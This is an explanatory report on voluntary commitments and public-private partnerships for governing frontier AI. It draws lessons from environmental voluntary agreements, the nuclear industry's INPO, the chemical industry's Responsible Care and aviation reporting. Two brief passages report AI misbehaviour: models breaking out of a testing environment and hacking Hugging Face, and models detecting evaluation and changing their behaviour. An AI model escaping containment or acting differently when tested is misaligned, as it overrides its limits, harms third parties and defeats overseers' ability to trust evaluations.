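# Coalitions and public-private partnerships in governing frontier AI

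## Why governments and AI companies make agreements, and how to judge them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that develop them. Governments oversee it partly by statute and partly through arrangements that need the companies' consent. Some of these arrangements are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law does not require companies to make. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Other arrangements are public-private partnerships, in which government and companies share the work of oversight on an ongoing basis, such as by testing models or responding to incidents. Many of these arrangements have the support of a coalition, a set of actors with different interests who back the same rule, pledge or institution.

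Economists who studied pollution developed most of the theory about such arrangements. Hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements were made from the early 1990s on, many of them in Europe. They raised the questions that now come up with AI: why a company would accept a cost that no law imposes, and whether its promise changes anything.

### What each side has that the other needs

Companies have the models, employ the people who understand them, and keep the records of how the models were trained and tested. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them beforehand. Governments can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access, sometimes including access to the weights, the numerical parameters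 that make up a trained model. Very few companies can grant this access. Belfield thought that international oversight could concentrate on five to ten of them, so a government that is refused by one company has very few others to ask.

Governments hold things that are harder to buy. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, describes the power to coerce as the one basic resource that the state does not share with even its most powerful citizens. Governments also have classified knowledge of threats, such as which foreign services are trying to steal model weights and how. Belfield expected companies to need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to keep weights safe from another state. Governments also award contracts and can lend legitimacy. A company that declares its own model safe is judging its own work, while a public body's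 finding may carry weight with customers, courts and voters.

This kind of trade is familiar in environmental policy. According to Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, firms use voluntary agreements to reduce their regulatory burden, build skills ahead of competitors and advertise good conduct to customers, while regulators get environmental protection with less confrontation and expense than through ordinary regulation.

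### Forms of arrangement

From the least binding to the most, the main forms are these:

- Pledge: a company publishes a promise, and if it breaks the promise it risks mainly its reputation.
- Testing agreement: a company gives a government body access to its models on negotiated terms, often for pre-deployment testing, the examination of a model by an outside body before general release.
- Co-regulation: law sets the duty, industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it, and a regulator can penalise a company that fails.
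- Joint development: government and companies build the models together, so that officials take part in the decisions they would otherwise only inspect.

Pledges differ according to who writes them. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses the term self-regulation only for commitments a firm makes alone. A safety framework, in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, counts as self-regulation if no government asked for it. In a negotiated agreement, the firm and the regulator bargain over the text. In a public programme, the regulator sets the goals and invites firms to meet them. The difference matters because a government promises not to legislate in a traditional negotiated agreement, but gives nothing in return for self-regulation and remains free to legislate at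 any time.

An arrangement can also become stricter over time. Belfield outlines how a duty to notify the government of a large training run might become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and later a requirement to get approval. Belfield also suggests that sharing test results might lead to an official decision on release. The paper's most ambitious proposal is a joint development project led by the United States, with allied governments and companies as partners.

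For now, much of frontier AI governance relies on non-binding agreements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same six questions to six AI governance arrangements. It describes voluntary laboratory commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six, but also as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. Rost stresses that these ratings are one analyst's judgement.

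### What a company will pay to avoid a rule

Companies sometimes have market reasons to make promises. Customers, employees or investors may reward them for it. The political reason is the background threat, the prospect of a binding rule or penalty if voluntary cooperation fails, and Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built the standard model of it. A company in the model compares the certain cost of a voluntary measure with the uncertain cost of the rule it would otherwise face. For a company that has done nothing on its own beforehand, the participation condition is

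$$C_v \le p \times C_r$$

where $C_v$ is the cost of the voluntary measure, $C_r$ the cost of the threatened rule and $p$ the probability that the rule arrives if the company refuses.

In a hypothetical case where a rule would cost a company 100 and the company sees a 40% chance that legislators will pass it, the company will accept a voluntary agreement that costs up to 40. If the company sees only a 10% chance, it will accept a cost of no more than 10. On this account, a government that announces it will not regulate lowers the most that companies will agree to voluntarily.

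A government gains from a voluntary deal when the deal is worth more than trying to legislate. Suppose the rule would be worth 100 to the public after all costs, and giving it a 0.4 chance of passing takes political effort worth 10. Pursuing legislation then has an expected value of 30, so the government does better with any deal worth more than that, even one well short of the ideal rule. Both sides gain from certainty, and the government saves the political effort. This is why Segerson and Miceli (1997) could show, in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists between a regulator and a single firm. The firm generally does more under the agreement when legislation is more likely, and a high enough probability can bring its effort to the best level for society, though it doesn't guarantee this.

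Their 1998 model takes the probability of the rule as given, but in practice both sides try to change it. If lobbying cuts that probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the most a company would pay for an agreement falls by 30, so lobbying can be worth up to 30 to the company. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a legislature open to such lobbying and finds that a voluntary agreement never reaches the social optimum.

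A company can also weaken the threat of legislation by behaving well. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm moves first. If it cleans up a little voluntarily, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into passing one. In the invented case, suppose the company spends 5 on visible safety work and this lowers the probability of the rule from 0.4 to 0.2. Without an agreement, it now faces a 0.2 chance of paying 100 in total and a 0.8 chance of paying only the 5, for an expected cost of 24. The most it will accept in an agreement therefore falls from 40 to 24, including the 5 already spent. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation lowers welfare where an agreement follows it and raises welfare where the regulator can only legislate. The result depends on the order of moves and on what the agreement contains. They note that an earlier model by Lyon and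 Maxwell, in which the regulator tries legislation first and offers a subsidised agreement only if the bill fails, gives the opposite answer.

Some work outside the models also suggests that the threat of regulation matters. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises a study which found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) disagrees, arguing that voluntary regulation is particularly valuable on its own and that mandatory rules in the background have downsides, though it also considers the worry that voluntary schemes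 suppress later mandatory ones.

### Free-riding, and what repairs it

The participation condition describes one company facing one government. Now suppose there are eight companies, and the rule would cost each of them 100. The probability of the rule is 0.4 if no company signs a pledge, and each signature lowers it by 0.05, so it falls to zero if all eight sign. As a group, the companies should accept a pledge costing up to 40 each. But each company decides for itself, and its own signature lowers its expected cost by only 5, so it will pay at most 5 to sign. In this example, no company would sign a pledge costing 20, even though each would be 20 better off if all signed than if none did.

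This is free-riding, which means enjoying the reputation or political relief that others' compliance brings without complying oneself. It does not always make an agreement fail. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100 in profit. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. If both join the agreement, each cuts to 8. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target for both. The table gives the profit of either firm, after any tax.

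| | The other firm joins | The other firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This firm joins | $96 | $84 |
| This firm refuses | $100 | $64 |

A firm does better by refusing if it expects the other to join, but by joining if it expects the other to refuse, since making all the cuts itself is still more profitable than paying the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the target is met in full. This is wasteful because one firm makes all the cuts, which leaves combined profits before tax at $184, compared with $192 under the tax. The outcome is also fragile, because with a target of 12 units the lone participant would earn $36, the same as it would have left after paying the tax, and both firms refusing would also be a stable outcome.

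The two examples have different outcomes because a single refusal has a different effect in each. In Dawson and Segerson's case, the tax depends on a clear collective target, so once one firm has refused, the other firm's choice determines whether the government imposes the tax. In the case of the eight companies, a single refusal changes little. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it should be closer to the two-firm case than most industries are. But this requires governments to tie the threat to who has joined or to a result they can measure, rather than vaguely suggesting that they may legislate some day.

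The other fix is to change the value of membership itself. A selective benefit is one that only participants receive, such as early access, legal certainty or cheaper insurance. In the eight-company case, a benefit worth 15, added to the 5 that each company would pay anyway, is enough to support the pledge that costs 20. A sanction of 15 on outsiders would also work, as would any mix of the two that adds up to 15.

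Some American environmental programmes have rewarded companies for joining, and others have not. The official terms of one Environmental Protection Agency programme, quoted in Innes and Sam (2008), gave companies no relief from enforcement for joining and no extra scrutiny for staying out. The agency's later Performance Track programme let members report less often and gave them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. For AI, Belfield proposes to make access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would both reward companies that accept and penalise those that refuse, since a company without the chips could not train a frontier model.

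Benefits of this kind have drawbacks, often for the public. *Voluntary incentives are no shortcut to pollution abatement* (Resources magazine, 1997) lists a workplace safety programme that rewarded firms already exceeding the standards with fewer inspections. Such a reward makes sense if the firms stay as safe as they were when they joined, but fewer inspections leave the government less able to find out if they don't.

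### Bootleggers and Baptists

Threats and benefits explain why companies join an arrangement, but not why a company would campaign for a binding rule alongside groups that distrust it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offered an explanation drawn from his time as a government economist. He had gone to Washington expecting to teach regulators how costly their rules were, but found that many already knew and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get the rules removed.

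His image comes from American laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives them a public justification. Bootleggers support them because they profit when Sunday drinkers turn to illegal sellers. Regulators also like the laws because they are easy to administer. The two groups don't have to like each other or even talk. Yandle's later *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory crude and noted that scholars had applied it to matters as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

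The theory is easy to apply to AI, but showing that it holds for a given law takes evidence. Suppose a bill requires every frontier developer to run expensive safety tests. Groups worried about catastrophe support the bill because they want the tests. A large company that already runs similar tests loses little, and gains if its smaller rivals have to start. The theory is a reason to check which companies a threshold exempts, whose existing practice becomes the standard, and which version of the text the commercial ally fights for. The rule may still be a good one, just as Sunday closing laws may have helped drinkers even though they also helped bootleggers.

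### Two definitions of capture

People may call a rule regulatory capture if it suits the companies it governs, and they use that phrase to mean at least two different things.

Stigler argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires its own regulation, which is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, industries want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hinder substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. They usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. They also think "as a rule" is too strong, because industries often fight costly regulation and lose.

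*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a more demanding test. It defines capture as the result or process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the interest of the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture in this sense has to show that the public lost something, that it was more than a single lapse, and that the industry brought it about. Stigler's account centres on the benefit to the industry, which one should normally expect to find.

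Stigler found that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways ran shorter hauls and so competed with trucks more directly. He took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese cite Carpenter's objection that states with long hauls may simply have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so the pattern could reflect safety concerns instead. They add that Stigler assumed, without establishing it, that private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both.

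The stricter definition of capture is more useful for AI agreements. Companies join voluntary agreements only if they get something in return, so a benefit to industry isn't enough to show capture.

### Five questions, and three measures of success

The theory suggests what to ask of any arrangement between a government and an industry, whether the industry runs reactors or trains AI models:

1. What induces companies to join? It may be a threat, a selective benefit or a market reason, and an inducement can fade after the signing.
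2. Who can stay out? If a company can refuse at little cost, the others carry its share or leave.
3. Who checks? A promise about conduct inside a laboratory means little unless somebody other than the company can observe that conduct.
4. What follows a breach? Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, counts three conditions of accountability: information about conduct, a forum that can demand justification, and a power to impose consequences. Publishing a report meets only the first.
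5. Who pays and appoints the checker? A tester who depends on the company for fees, access or the next appointment has a reason to go easy on it.

The answers bear on three kinds of success that are easy to run together: signing, complying and reducing harm.

The number of signatures is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Fleckinger and Glachant measure a firm's costs from the point where it has already done everything that pays for itself. A pledge to keep doing those things costs nothing, so it satisfies the participation condition however likely the government is to carry out its threat, even if that probability is zero. A government with no credible threat can therefore still get every firm to sign if the agreement requires nothing new. A short list of signatories may also accompany a good result, as in Dawson and Segerson's two-firm case, where only one firm signed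 but the target was met.

Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so a firm can sign one and not comply. Glachant therefore models both whether a firm accepts a target and whether it meets it. Judging an AI company's compliance might involve checking whether it ran the promised tests on the version it released and whether it acted on the results.

Even perfect compliance doesn't show that an agreement reduced harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If the study that Boston College summarises is right, the threat of regulation reduced emissions, and a count of kept promises would wrongly credit the promises. The comparison is harder for AI because the gravest harms are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that an agreement works. AI also has no equivalent of an emissions meter. Testing comes closest, but Rost notes that recent models can detect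 that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

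## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two industry programmes founded after disasters

Two American industries responded to disasters by setting up programmes to police themselves. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, US chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. In both industries, companies feared that the public and legislators would blame all of them for one company's failings.

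The two programmes were very different. INPO sent inspectors into its members' plants, and a federal regulator could shut a plant down. Responsible Care began with neither inspectors nor penalties. Economists later found that its members cut pollution no faster than other chemical makers, and perhaps more slowly.

### How INPO works

The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* puts public support for nuclear power at 69% in 1977 and 46% in 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new industry body. The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because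 an accident at any operator could ruin the rest.

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at a plant, watching crews work and comparing what it sees with INPO's standards. Some team members come from other utilities, so they know the job and can use what they learn when they return. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry.

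Each evaluation has traditionally ended in a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO gives the grade to the company and keeps it from the public. But the member companies' chief executives meet once a year, and according to Rees, INPO's president showed them each utility's grade by name. An executive whose company had a bad grade had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could close theirs.

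A bad evaluation can also cost a company money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO's close link to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. The insurer uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what premium to charge.

Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides the background threat, since it is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can revoke their licences. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, draws a comparison with INPO. It reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

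The companies that INPO inspects also fund it and choose its leaders. According to INPO's description in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, members elect a board each year made up of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, and the board elects INPO's president. The funding arrangement discourages leniency, however, because each utility pays mostly for inspections of other companies' plants and has no reason to want those inspections to be lenient.

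### Pressure on a company that resisted

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far this pressure reached. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. In the mid-1980s, NRC managers put Peach Bottom among six plants that needed more inspection. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded by putting the manager of its well-rated Limerick plant in charge of both plants, with orders to strengthen oversight at Peach Bottom, according to a letter it sent the NRC in January 1988.

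The changes didn't work. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, a date that the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) confirms. According to TMIA's summary of the case, operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having paper-ball fights. INPO returned that October and found little sign that the company had held senior managers to account for conditions at the plant. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings INPO's team checked were out of date, some by as many as 15 revisions.

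In January 1988 INPO took its criticism of the company's leadership to the top. The chairman and the president left soon afterwards, and the plant began to restart in 1989. Rees treats the case as evidence of what the industry could do to a failing member. It is also evidence of how much the industry needed the regulator, because INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, yet the top managers kept their jobs until the NRC's order had stopped the plant from earning anything. INPO's own power was that it could tell a board of directors, with the authority of the rest of the industry, that its executives were the problem.

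Commonwealth Edison, which ran the country's largest nuclear programme, resisted for longer. A 1997 INPO report, covered by Nuclear Engineering International when it became public, concluded that the company's programme had "never run well". Two of the company's plants were shut when the report came out. INPO had existed for almost 18 years by then, and peer pressure had evidently not been enough to fix its largest member.

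### What INPO's record can show

The safety record of American reactors improved over INPO's first three decades. By INPO's account, a typical reactor in the early 1980s had about seven automatic shutdowns a year and ran at about 63% of capacity. By 2010, a typical reactor had none in a year and ran at about 91%. Safety systems trigger these shutdowns, so the decline suggests that plants were running with fewer upsets.

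These figures aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement INPO caused, because nearly all the operators joined at once, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, crews gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. Any of these changes could have reduced shutdowns without INPO.

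In September 1989 INPO's president wrote to the NRC to object to what INPO saw as inappropriate regulatory use of plant performance indicators (Taylor 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*). Such indicators help operators learn, but once a regulator can penalise operators for a poor figure, they have an incentive to manage the figure itself.

The system's best-known failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, but neither the NRC inspectors who worked at the site nor the INPO teams that visited regularly had found it.

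The NRC had a chance to find it sooner. In autumn 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year to check for cracked nozzles, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern for the owner's finances had driven much of that decision. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. A second checker adds less protection than it seems to if both checkers rely on the same company for information.

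Critics of INPO also object to its secrecy. Its defenders say plant staff speak openly because their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people who live near a reactor can't learn its grade or find out whether the owner acted on a warning. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports that the agency held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The objection is strongest when the regulator fails too, as at Davis-Besse, because outsiders then have no way to notice.

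INPO membership remains voluntary, which mattered little while every operator joined. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new reactor companies are now reluctant to join. Only one of nine such start-ups had signed up, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. Scott Morris, a former NRC official quoted in the Futurism article, says businesses question any spending that doesn't directly help their profits. He also says the NRC has in effect delegated part of its oversight of operator training to INPO, so a company that stays out could also leave a gap in public regulation.

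### Responsible Care in its first decade

Chemical makers had a similar reputational problem. According to their trade association, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

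A company could therefore avoid the programme by not joining the association, and most did. King and Lenox counted about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 160 took part in 1996. Participants tended to be larger companies, and their plants made up about a third of the total.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. One code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

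Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

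King and Lenox used this arrangement to test whether shame, shared values and the exchange of good methods can change companies' behaviour without penalties. If they can, members should have improved faster than other companies, but if penalties are necessary, some companies would have joined for the reputation and done little.

Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. It gave them 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the quantity of a spill that triggers a duty to report it. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured each plant against that:

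$$RE_{it} = E_{it} - E^{*}_{it}$$

Here $E_{it}$ is the weighted emissions of plant $i$ in year $t$, and $E^{*}_{it}$ is the amount predicted from its number of employees and branch of the industry. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than others like it.

Companies that were dirtier by this measure were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison, which controlled for size, starting emissions and public visibility. The effect was no longer statistically significant in a second test that controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. So King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care hadn't sped up improvement than that it had slowed it.

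The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same decade. After 1990 the rate of improvement rose among non-members but not among members. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the programme helped by turning outside attention towards companies that had not joined. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry's progress was due mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

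### Correcting for who joined

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce joined to get help, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. If companies that already planned to cut emissions joined, the programme would look better than it was.

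Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias. For companies with several plants, they used pressures on one plant to predict whether the whole company would join. In their example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but would not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. If that is right, researchers can use emissions at the Louisiana plant to estimate the effect of membership itself. The method fails if a company develops cleaner equipment for one plant and then installs it at the others, a possibility they checked with statistical tests.

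The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

I would put much more weight on the absence of an improvement than on the 15.9% estimate. King and Lenox also found no improvement. An earlier version of the paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, with 2,735 plants, found no average reduction from membership either, and only some of its tests showed an increase in air pollution intensity, of 7–9%.

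The programme's record on accidents looks better. Estimates for 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, suggest that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.66 by another. An explosion stops production and makes the news, whereas a plant can emit a little more than its neighbours without anyone noticing. Companies may therefore have had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, even without penalties.

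Members also received a benefit from the government. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are those not triggered by a recent event at the plant. This selective benefit is odd, because the programme did not verify what its members did.

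### Adding an outside auditor

The association announced in 2002 that it would require independent certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The change allows a useful comparison because the programme had already run for years without independent certification.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

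One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but don't require any particular level of emissions. A plant with a well-documented system can therefore pass even if it pollutes more than its neighbours. Another possible reason is that certification had less to add by 2002, when government rules covered about 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The programme continues, with more than 150 companies taking part in 2023, according to the trade publication 3E.

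### Why the two programmes may have turned out differently

King and Lenox draw on Rees for several differences between the nuclear and chemical programmes. INPO had fewer members, and they competed less because regulation limited competition between utilities. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a utility that ignored its peers. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and expert enough to understand what they see.

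The certification studies help narrow this down. Certification brought in outsiders, but they didn't measure emissions, and their findings didn't have a regulator's backing. An INPO team watches operators at work, and its report can affect a company's insurance bill or reach an agency that can close the plant. If this explanation is right, an auditor's independence matters less than what the auditor examines and what happens after a bad report.

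The nature of the harm may matter too. King and Lenox note that chemical makers set out to protect their shared reputation, which a trade association can do by improving public perception instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear operators were less able to do this because publicity cannot hide a reactor meltdown.

However, economists compared Responsible Care's members with companies that stayed out, while INPO's reputation for success rests mostly on industry-wide trends and case studies. Responsible Care would also have looked like a success by the standard usually applied to INPO, because emissions fell by half. INPO plausibly did better, but nobody has been able to test it in the same way.

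### Proposals for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that AI companies should build a system of peer review like INPO's. He says they should do so because they have the experts, and review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". He thinks INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning about risks and left binding rules and penalties to others. Victor discloses that he sits on INPO's advisory board.

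He sees two obstacles. The first is that few AI companies will lend out their best engineers or let trade secrets leave the company. The body would therefore have to hire its own reviewers, which he thinks is possible because enough engineers care about the problem. The second is that government seems to have lost the ability to make credible threats to intervene. This is a serious gap in a plan modelled on INPO, because Peach Bottom's managers held out for a long time before the NRC acted.

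*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper, draws narrower lessons from aviation and nuclear power and makes recommendations for existing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The paper treats such groups as one part of governance and addresses two of its seven recommendations to national regulators.

The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly proposed following institutions other than the nuclear and chemical programmes. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, like the aviation regulator, could block a release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority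 (FINRA), which polices American brokers under federal supervision. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that by September OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea.

A FINRA for AI would differ from INPO mainly in its formal powers. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, before Google adopted the structure. A proposal in Lawfare would have Congress require every company above certain thresholds to join.

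A body may not use its formal powers. Fortune (2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. It also reports that FINRA labelled no firm high-risk in the first year it could, although a consultancy identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Smaller AI companies have the opposite worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accuses the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

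### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

The case for an AI equivalent of INPO depends on whether AI companies would suffer from one another's accidents as nuclear operators do. Victor told KPBS, in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that nuclear companies realised their industry was only as viable as its worst performer, so they all had an interest in policing each other.

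There is some sign of the same thing in AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Accord after that and other incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. So incidents at a few companies led to demands on others. But signing this voluntary pledge cost the companies very little compared with what Three Mile Island cost the utilities, even though the pledge calls for outside auditors.

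AI companies' financial exposure to one another's accidents is weaker still. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one reactor can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay the victims, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. The utilities also share losses through their mutual insurer. AI companies have no comparable arrangement. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that AI labs should answer for the damage their own rogue agents do, which would not spread the liability across the industry.

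Competition gives AI companies less reason to support such a programme than nuclear utilities had. When INPO was taking shape, most utilities had their own territories and could not win customers because another had an accident. A business that loses trust in one AI model can often switch to another, so an AI company may gain revenue from a rival's accident. Live Science describes AI companies as hostages in a different sense: if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, which gives them a reason to speed up. AI companies would support a body like INPO only if a rival's accident would hurt them enough that they wanted inspectors in its laboratory and accepted them in their own.

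Legislators could create some of that exposure. In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of accidents, and a similar rule could make each frontier developer liable for part of the damage that any one of them causes. Google would have a financial reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests. The rule would also have to cover new entrants. A start-up with little money and no established reputation has less to lose from an industry-wide disaster and, judging by the nuclear start-ups, may not join by choice.

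## Aviation: pooled safety data and certification delegated to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, airlines and aircraft designs, and it can impose fines or ground pilots, airlines and aircraft. It doesn't have the staff to watch every flight or check every drawing, so it depends on the industry for information and labour. Pilots and airlines report what went wrong, and employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of their own companies' work on the FAA's behalf. The shared reports helped make American airliners safer, but the manufacturer approvals missed a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

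### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. According to Flying's *ASRS*, the crash prompted the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA set up in 1975 to collect reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

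Pilots may hesitate to report their mistakes to the FAA because it can suspend their licences. The FAA therefore funds a reporting system run by NASA, which knows aviation but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the system's terms, explains that the agency expected more reports if NASA received them and kept the reporters anonymous.

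Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Its staff also delete anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the originals, and a regulation bars it from using the reports to punish anyone. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

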